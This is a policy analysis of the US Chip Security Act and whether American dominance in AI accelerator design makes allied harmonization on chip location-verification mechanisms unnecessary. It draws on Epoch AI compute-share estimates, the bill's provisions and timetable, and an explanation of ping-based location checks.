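# Does US dominance in AI chip design make allied agreement on chip security unnecessary?

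## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running artificial intelligence models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A frontier AI company may connect a hundred thousand or more accelerators to train one system. Data and algorithms spread easily around the world, whereas an accelerator is a physical object that a government can count or keep from a rival. This is the main reason O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, regard hardware as a promising place to apply rules. They also cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for these chips need affect few others.

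The United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still got chips into the country. Congress is now close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require accelerators sent abroad to come with some means of detecting diversion. Congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put it into the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the final version. Most of the companies that design accelerators are American, but most of the factories that make them are in other countries, which raises the question of whether Washington needs those countries' agreement.

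### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, launched the Blackwell data centre GPU in 2024. It designed the chip and owns the design, but it pays other companies to manufacture it. The processor is made by TSMC, a foundry, meaning a company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs. TSMC does this work in Taiwan and, more recently, in Phoenix, Arizona, with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs in South Korea, and Micron, an American company, makes its stacks in Taiwan and Japan. The processor and memory are then joined into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC mounts two Blackwell processor dies and eight HBM stacks on a shared slab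 of silicon, using a process it calls CoWoS. All of its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, so a die made in Phoenix travels some 7,000 miles for packaging. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished product, which goes to a data centre in the United States or abroad.

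Most of this comes from Nvidia's annual report, filed in February 2026, which describes the company's supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia. That is hard to reconcile with some of the campaigning for the new law. "We manufacture these chips", wrote Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. But Americans design the chips, and a finished Blackwell can go from Taiwan to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States.

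### What a chip security mechanism is for

A chip security mechanism is a hardware, firmware, software or physical measure that shows where a chip is or what state it is in. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the House of Representatives a broad definition as part of the Chip Security Act, one that includes periodic audits at the customer's site as well as automatic location checks.

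The automatic kind, location verification, usually works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with an attestation, a signed statement about its identity or state that an outsider can check. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone who interferes with the connection can add delay but cannot remove it. As Dorsey points out, cheating therefore enlarges the area where the chip might be, and an implausibly large area is itself a reason to investigate.

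One reason governments want chip security is that export controls work only if officials can find out, after the sale, who has a chip and whether it has moved through a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US controls depend on this ability but do not provide it. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, smuggled into China in 2024. Such figures are rough because smuggling is hidden.

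Trade is another motive. The sponsors of the original 2025 bill expected better detection to allow looser controls and larger shipments to partner countries, according to a text published by the House Select Committee on China. If officials can see where chips go, they have less need to refuse a sale to Malaysia, for example, for fear that the chips will end up in Shenzhen.

Some researchers want chips to do much more than reveal their location. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an "operating license": a security module on the chip would block it from running unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a digital key. The report also describes chips that could prove to an outsider how much computation a training run had used, without exposing the developer's data. Existing accelerators already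 have some of the necessary parts, but CNAS estimated that hardening them against a determined owner would take 18 months to four years. Finding stolen chips and policing the training of AI models both call for chip security mechanisms, but they may require very different things from other countries.

### The claim and its opponents

The claim is that a US mandate legally requiring accelerators to carry security mechanisms would be enough without harmonization. Harmonization is an agreement among chip-producing states to impose the same or compatible requirements. The allied producer states are chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chips, memory, materials or chipmaking tools.

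Nobody seems to have argued this claim in full, so the version examined here is a reconstruction from several sources. Dorsey and CAIS Action Fund argue for a US law and do not discuss allied agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Huizenga's text puts the duty on designers and exempts firms that only fabricate chips. The combined argument is that designers decide what goes into a chip, Congress can regulate the leading designers, and Congress can therefore decide what goes into most of the world's AI chips. It would be unfair to attribute this argument to the bill's supporters, who were advocating a domestic law and had no reason to discuss diplomacy.

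The bill has many supporters, and its sponsors come from both parties. Huizenga, a Republican, leads it with Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker in January 2027, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

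CNAS, by contrast, wanted both a US programme and allied agreement. It warned that on-chip governance would be "of limited effectiveness without international buy-in" and urged talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The summary of its report offers little support for that warning beyond a comparison with other kinds of technology governance. More usefully, the summary notes that only a small number of countries would need to coordinate for every cutting-edge chip to have the mechanisms. That is a reason to think harmonization is achievable, but it doesn't show whether harmonization is necessary.

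Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, is blunter. He argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's technological development without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. But he is writing about export controls in general, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still believe that Congress can put a location check into Nvidia's products without allied help. Congress seems to treat the two matters differently. The same defence package contains the Match Act, which targets sales of chipmaking tools to China by firms such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Under that bill, Eastland reports, US officials first negotiate with key allies and then impose controls extraterritorially. Huizenga's text on chip security has no negotiating stage. The difference makes some sense, because the toolmakers are foreign and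 the main accelerator designers are American.

Others favour common rules for reasons largely unrelated to who designs the chips. O'Gara and colleagues worry about regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to whichever country has the lightest rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin among allied states with a registry of chips, then add a chain of custody and later on-chip hardware, and finally withhold chips from states that stay out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the commercial argument that a chipmaker would rather meet one multilateral standard than run several compliance lines. If that is right, harmonization might be worth having even where a US mandate could work without it.

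### Six premises

For the claim to hold in its strongest form, six things have to be true.

1. US companies design nearly all the computing power that matters. The right measure is computing power, since one new accelerator can do the work of many old ones. Which power "matters" depends on the purpose, and a chip that Huawei designs in China may count for one purpose and be irrelevant to another.
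2. US law can bind those chips wherever anyone makes or sells them. A rule that applied only at American ports would miss a chip on its way from Taiwan to Singapore.
3. Designers can build the mechanism in, and keep it sound, without rules from the states where the chip is made. A design can be correct and the finished product compromised, for instance if somebody at a packaging or assembly plant copies the secret key with which the chip signs its answers.
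4. Buyers cannot switch to chips outside the mandate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, takes the opposite possibility seriously: embedded US oversight could create openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel whose products look politically neutral, even if they are no better technically.
5. The United States can check compliance abroad without help from host governments. A chip that stops answering may be broken, unplugged or in a smuggler's warehouse, and at some point a person has to go and look.
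6. Parties to a later treaty would accept the result. China, for one, would have to trust readings from chips that American companies designed under an American law.

Multiplying the first three gives coverage, the share of the world's AI computing power that is subject to the requirement and carries a mechanism that works in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that US companies designed 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, that US law reached 90 per cent of that, and that the mechanism was sound on 90 per cent of the chips it reached. Coverage would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. People with something to hide would seek out the remaining quarter. As buyers switched to chips designed elsewhere, the US design share would also fall year by year.

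### Three goals

Few people need all six premises at once. How many they need depends on what they want the mandate to achieve.

Stopping smuggling now is the least demanding goal. The chips to find are the ones that US export law already controls, so it makes no difference how many accelerators Huawei produces for the Chinese market. US law has to reach the chips, the mechanism has to survive smugglers' attempts to defeat it, and somebody has to be able to follow up an alarm in a foreign country. Some evidence already suggests that a designer can impose terms on customers abroad without any allied statute. In late November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The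 tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. A cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has every reason to comply, so a harder test is a buyer who intended from the start to pass the chips on.

Keeping coverage over time is harder. A mandate that covers most of the world's computing power in 2027 could cover much less in 2032 if Chinese production grows or if buyers turn to new designers elsewhere. The drafters of the Chip Security Act evidently thought this possible, since Huizenga's text would let the Secretary of Commerce waive the requirements, subject to several conditions, if enough foreign chips not covered by them built up. Park does not discuss chip security, but his argument also applies here. Allied decisions about selling memory and chipmaking tools help determine how many accelerators China can make for itself, and a US mandate on designers would cover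 none of those accelerators.

Treaty verification, in which the parties to an international AI agreement check that the others are complying, is the most demanding goal. For that purpose, an untracked accelerator is a problem no matter who designed it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a regime they consider technically sufficient. Every new AI chip in scope is tracked from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, and any factory whose output the parties cannot track stops production. They think this is feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies: TSMC for fabrication and packaging, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML for the most advanced lithography machines. Only one of these companies, the memory maker Micron, is American. The paper covers technical feasibility but not sovereignty, so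 it does not say how the parties would get access to the plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a treaty could also require the parties to evaluate one another's chip designs and test fabricated chips for the agreed mechanisms. To track chips from fabrication, inspectors would need to enter factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and a US statute addressed to chip designers does not by itself give them access.

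## How much of the world's AI computing power do US companies design?

US companies designed about 95 per cent of the world's AI computing power, counting the leading accelerators sold up to the end of 2025. That figure follows from estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI. The institute puts Nvidia's share of the cumulative computing power at about 65 per cent and Google's at about 18 per cent. AMD, Amazon and Huawei came next, and Huawei is the only one of the five based outside the United States.

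The first premise looks sound, at least for chips already sold. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because chip companies seldom publish how many accelerators they sell. US companies also design a much larger share of chips than a new law would cover in its first years.

### Counting chips that nobody reports

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024. Its analysts divide the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's maximum, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, the designers in the database sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing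 the cumulative total to about 20 million.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's quarterly revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. It divides the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and about 2.5 million Blackwells.

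Google has been renting out its TPUs rather than selling them, so it has no chip sales to report to investors. The analysts therefore estimate what Google pays Broadcom, the American company that helps design TPUs and orders them from TSMC. They divide their estimate for 2025, $12 billion to $13 billion, by a price per chip calculated from the cost of silicon, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's profit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the resulting TPU stock at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Amazon's chips are easier to count because the company has disclosed that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026.

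The evidence is weakest for Huawei, the company that matters most to the premise of US dominance. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 of its Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the research firm SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI chose 800,000, partly because the Commerce figure may include only chips that China made without foreign suppliers. If Epoch AI's figure is wrong, it is probably too high, which would understate the US share.

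In most of the database's 90 per cent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, and some central estimates have changed by almost as large a factor. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 per cent. Such revisions make it hard to be sure whether Amazon has overtaken AMD, but they matter little for the American total, because an error about Amazon or Google mostly changes which American company is credited with the computing power.

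### Two routes to 95 per cent

US companies designed roughly 95 per cent or more of the world's cumulative AI computing power as of the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total. Epoch AI assigns every Huawei chip to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. It gives two reasons to expect none: buyers in most countries can get better American chips, and Washington has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may bring criminal or administrative penalties. Chinese companies also own Nvidia and AMD chips, so Huawei's share must be smaller than about 5 per cent, and every other designer in the count is American.

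A direct count gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The total of 710,000 is about 3.5 per cent of 20 million, which would put the American share closer to 96 per cent. Epoch has since added Cambricon, a Beijing designer, to its database. Cambricon sold about 135,000 of its main accelerator over the two years, each worth roughly a quarter of an H100, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the non-American share.

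The American share would remain high even if the estimates were substantially wrong. If every American figure were too high by a factor of 1.5, and Huawei's true output were at the top of the range for both years, the American share would still be about 94 per cent. If only the Huawei estimate were wrong, Huawei would need to have sold three times the central estimate for the American share to fall to 90 per cent.

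Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, and its publications about this year suggest that the American share has risen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, nearly three times what Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 together.

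### What the count leaves out

The database omits several makers, which Epoch AI thinks likely hold less than 10 per cent of the world's stock between them. If they held the full 10 per cent and none were American, the US share would fall to about 86 per cent. But the omitted companies that Epoch AI names are all American: Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Counting them would raise the US share, while counting Chinese designers other than Huawei and Cambricon, which are also omitted, would lower it. The estimate doesn't show how much of the omitted stock is American.

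Smuggling doesn't change the US share of chip design. The smuggled chips are American designs, and they're already in the total because Nvidia booked the revenue when it sold them. But smuggling does change who owns the computing power, which makes it harder to estimate the design share from ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the official figures raises China's share of ownership from about 5.5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, so subtracting China's share in the current edition gives an American design share that is several points too low.

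Rented computing power can mislead in a similar way. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing power from data centres abroad. Those chips appear in the ownership data under the cloud company that bought them. Renting them out doesn't change who designed them, and a location check would find them where the owner says they are.

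Chip specifications are also an imperfect guide to performance. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure for its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is about double the 16-bit one. Even an accurate figure would describe only peak arithmetic, and the useful work an accelerator does also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training models, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for running them.

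Different measures of AI computing capacity can give very different results. Epoch AI has built an index of capacity for agentic inference, the running of AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Designers' shares would presumably differ under the index too, but only an enormous shift would raise Huawei's 3.5 per cent share enough to threaten the premise of US dominance.

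### Chips, money and new sales

Counting chips overstates the share of companies that make weaker ones. Nvidia's 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells, roughly 4 million TPUs from 2024 and 2025, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends add up to about 13.7 million chips, of which Huawei's are 9 per cent. This rough total leaves out AMD, Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market and older models, all of which would lower Huawei's share. Still, it shows that Huawei's share can look more than twice as large by chip count as by computing power. Chip counts also overstate China's share as a buyer. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, using Epoch AI's customs-based data, that China has acquired about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips since 2022 but about 10 per cent of the computing power.

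Market shares by revenue are also misleading, because they understate how much computing power Google and Amazon design. Nvidia took in $111 billion from computing products between February and October 2025, about nine times the $12 billion to $13 billion that Google spent on TPUs in the whole year. Yet Nvidia's lead in cumulative computing power is less than four to one, because its chips are more expensive for the computing power they provide. A Blackwell in a large system costs perhaps $37,000 and has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, or some $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, or roughly $5,200 per H100-equivalent, because its supplier takes a smaller margin than Nvidia does. Policymakers who relied on revenue shares might draft a mandate that covered only Nvidia, and miss something like a third of the computing power.

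New sales are the better guide to what a mandate could cover, since it would apply mainly to chips not yet sold. *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, from the data graphics site Voronoi, gives sales for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Huawei's share was just under 3 per cent, so the American share of new computing power was about 97 per cent.

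### Who counts as an American designer?

In all these shares, a chip counts as American if an American company owns the design, but other firms, not all of them American, do some of the engineering. Google designs the architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom does the physical design, which turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can print. Meta has a similar arrangement with Broadcom for its own chips. Amazon designs Trainium through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli-founded company it acquired, and also works with the American firm Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip.

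Trainium still counts as a US-designed chip. Amazon decides what the chip must do, and could tell Alchip to include a security module as easily as it specifies the memory. But engineers in Taipei might lay out that module, and a US law would reach them only through Amazon. The Chip Security Act places duties on designers, which works best when a single company both specifies a chip and lays it out, as Nvidia mostly does. This approach works somewhat less well for custom chips, which are becoming more common.

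Chip sales are also becoming more complicated. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, so Google designs chips that Broadcom sells to Anthropic. All three companies are American, so for now the complication stays within the US.

### Why 95 per cent of designs is not 95 per cent coverage

A mandate takes effect when a chip is made or sold, and it may cover only some of those chips. The bill before Congress, for example, concerns exported accelerators.

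Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power is 100 units when a mandate takes effect, and none of it has a security mechanism. Over the next year the stock doubles to 200 units. American companies design 95 of the 100 new units, and 30 per cent of those go abroad. A mandate on new exports then covers 28.5 of the 200 units, or about 14 per cent of the world's computing power. If it also covered new chips that stay in the United States, it would cover 95 units, or 47.5 per cent.

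The growth rate in this illustration is on the low side. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though that period includes the surge of 2023, and the most recent annual figure is the 2.6-fold growth mentioned above. The 30 per cent looks too high for current sales. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, and 何 gives 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. The other 22 per cent includes chips China designed for itself, so perhaps a fifth of new American-designed computing power now goes abroad. The estimate is based on customs records, which work because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, but a chip sold to one country may still end up in another.

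Coverage of the world's AI computing power under different assumptions, with US companies designing 95 per cent of new chips throughout:

| Assumptions | Mandate on new exports only | Mandate on all new US-designed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles in one year, 30% go abroad | 28.5 of 200 (14%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Stock doubles again in the second year, 30% go abroad | 85.5 of 400 (21%) | 285 of 400 (71%) |
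| Stock grows 2.6-fold in one year, 30% go abroad | 45.6 of 260 (18%) | 152 of 260 (58%) |
| Stock grows 2.6-fold in one year, 20% go abroad | 30.4 of 260 (12%) | 152 of 260 (58%) |

As old chips become a smaller part of the total, the share of the world's AI computing power covered by a mandate on all new American designs would rise towards 95 per cent. It would rise faster in practice, because accelerators wear out or become uneconomic after perhaps three to six years. A mandate on exports would never cover more than 28.5 per cent, or 19 per cent if a fifth of chips go abroad.

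An export mandate would miss the chips in a Google data centre in Iowa, which is a problem for verifying a treaty but not for catching smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many of those chips are in the United States, where an export rule doesn't apply to them, and China would hardly accept a system that tracked the chips in Malaysia and ignored the ones in Virginia. Closing that gap requires a decision by Congress about American data centres, which no ally has to agree to.

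Chips sold before a mandate are a problem even for the narrower goal. Suppose that in the illustration 30 per cent of the old American-designed stock was already abroad. After a year, 28.5 units abroad would have the mechanism and 28.5 would not, so a smuggler trying to avoid location checks could choose from half of the American-designed computing power outside the United States. After a second year of doubling, the share without it would fall to a quarter. Delaying the mandate makes the starting stock larger. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 has grown at the recent rate, it will reach roughly 50 million by the start of 2027.

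Software could bring some of those older chips under a mandate. But so far Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 GPUs, less than 1.5 per cent of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells the company had shipped outside China by October 2025.

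## What would a US mandate require, and which chips would it reach?

The Chip Security Act would probably reach nearly every American-designed accelerator that goes to a foreign data centre, even if the chip never enters the United States. It would not cover accelerators inside the United States, and it could do little about chips that foreign companies design. Its reach is somewhat uncertain for chips shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a third country, because the bill relies on triggers in existing export law, whose reach varies with the buyer's country.

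Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed, Eastland reports. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill that contains it, as they have every year for half a century. The negotiators had not released the final wording, but people close to the talks told Eastland that the chip bills had changed very little. The version Huizenga offered as an amendment in June is therefore the best guide to the final law.

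### Which chips, and when

Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary of Commerce must require a security mechanism on any "covered integrated circuit product" that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The definition relies on the Commerce Department's classification numbers for controlled goods, mainly 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", a phrase that could affect foreign designs.

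Commerce's October 2023 version of 3A090 covers data centre chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Google's seventh-generation TPU scores roughly 36,000.

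The bill leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and any chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres. The last exclusion could leave out some chips that smugglers trade. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which found that smugglers have dealt in Nvidia's AD102 series, which Nvidia uses in gaming cards, as well as the A100 and H100.

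Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the bill by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", Eastland reports. The bill also covers some shipments between foreign countries, because it takes its definitions from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which counts such shipments as reexports. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore trigger the requirement if US export law applies to the chip.

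An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought its servers in 2024 and sells them to another Malaysian company in 2028. On a natural reading, the chips would need a mechanism for the second sale, although they did not for the first. The mandate could therefore reach some older chips, but only if their sellers obey the law.

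The bill is less clear about who has to comply. The requirement applies to the product, and the Secretary must ask the public for input on which categories of people it binds. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed that the duty would fall on exporters. The bill exempts foundries from building in security mechanisms, but Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a covered chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. TSMC might therefore have to answer questions about chips whose security is Nvidia's responsibility. CBO expects companies to already have the information and estimates the cost at less than $214 million a year, the level at which Congress's rules on burdens for private business take effect.

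### What counts as a security mechanism

Huizenga's text accepts four kinds of mechanism, and a chip may need only one:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location checks, which time a chip's replies;
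- any other method that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

A company that wants to certify its own chips has to show that it keeps continuous and secure control over them, including their repair and disposal. That suits Amazon or Google, which run their own data centres, but not a company that gives up control of its servers when it sells them. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and customers. For example, it could require pings in Southeast Asia and accept paperwork from a long-standing customer in Germany.

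Audits are less effective if the customer knows when the auditors are coming. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones because an owner could otherwise move the evidence. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but this objection doesn't depend on it. The bill would let Commerce write surprise visits into its rules but wouldn't require it to.

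The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The renewable operating licence that CNAS proposed goes well beyond what the bill would require. However, the bill does not ban these measures, and it leaves Commerce's other powers over exports unchanged.

The reporting requirement has become weaker during drafting. In the March text, which Rehman quotes, Commerce had to issue a rule that "includes" a duty to tell its export control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. In the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Commerce may also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but it doesn't have to. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly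 because it could help to verify a treaty later. The record would also help against smuggling, because a chip's location is of little use to an official who doesn't know where the chip is supposed to be.

### The timetable

The deadlines run from the day the president signs the bill.

| Time after enactment | What has to happen | Date, if the president signs in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
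| 270 days | Commerce publishes proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on covered chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed, and repeats this annually for three years | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | As late as December 2030, after the first assessment |

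The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the basic mechanisms, according to Rehman, who suspects that industry pressure led to the later deadline. The extra half-year matters because the stock of chips is growing fast. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 keep growing 2.6-fold a year, they will reach about 84 million in the middle of 2027 and about 135 million by the end of that year. If a fifth of the chips added in those six months go abroad, around 10 million more H100-equivalents will be in foreign data centres before the mandate begins. Commerce could act before the deadline, however.

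The June text also weakened the basic requirement. The March text would have required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text would require this only as far as Commerce's own report to Congress recommends. A cautious report in July 2027 could therefore lead to a modest rule in December.

### How a ping locates a chip

Most of the technical argument concerns ping-based checks. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues against satellite positioning, the obvious alternative, because the signals often can't get through data centre walls and a cheat can fake them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the ping method using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia.

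1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. A registry holds the matching public key and the place where the chip should be.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, such as a data centre in Singapore, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Because the number is different every time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
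4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the registry.
5. The server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be, allowing 100 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip.
6. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time. Other landmarks can do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

A chip in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water from Singapore, might reply to a server in Singapore in four milliseconds, including delays in the network equipment. That would put the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would need almost 20 milliseconds. The four-millisecond reply would therefore show that the chip isn't in China, though not whether it is in the right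 building.

A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is. If the Malaysian data centre has a poor connection and the shortest round trip is 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 kilometres of the server. That range includes Hainan, though the chip may never have left Malaysia. It is also harder to rule out China when a chip is supposed to be near the border. If the chip is 200 kilometres from China, even a server next door must get its answer in under two milliseconds. The method therefore works best with many landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be.

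The figure of 100 kilometres per millisecond of round trip assumes the signal travels through fibre. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond through air, so a limit that holds for any connection would be 150 kilometres per millisecond of round trip. A ten-millisecond reply then gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres instead of 1,000. The conclusion in the Malaysian example doesn't change, because a four-millisecond reply gives a limit of 600 kilometres, still far short of Hainan.

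Transformer notes that the method doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or expose the data the chip is processing, which should make the method easier for foreign customers to accept. Better timing can't make up for a poorly protected key, because the server measures the distance to whatever holds the key. Nor can it show whether a chip in the right building is being rented over the internet by a customer in Shenzhen.

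### What would it cost, and would it work?

The most thorough public assessment of ways to verify chips' locations is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible, and rated pings above inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners send chips in for examination. Pings are also more cost-effective than visiting data centres, and their advantage grows with the number of chips. CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

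CSET concluded that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's judgement deserves more weight because it is newer and covers a larger system, with inspections and a body to run the servers. Even so, neither study suggests that cost would be a good reason to abandon the idea, given that one large accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars.

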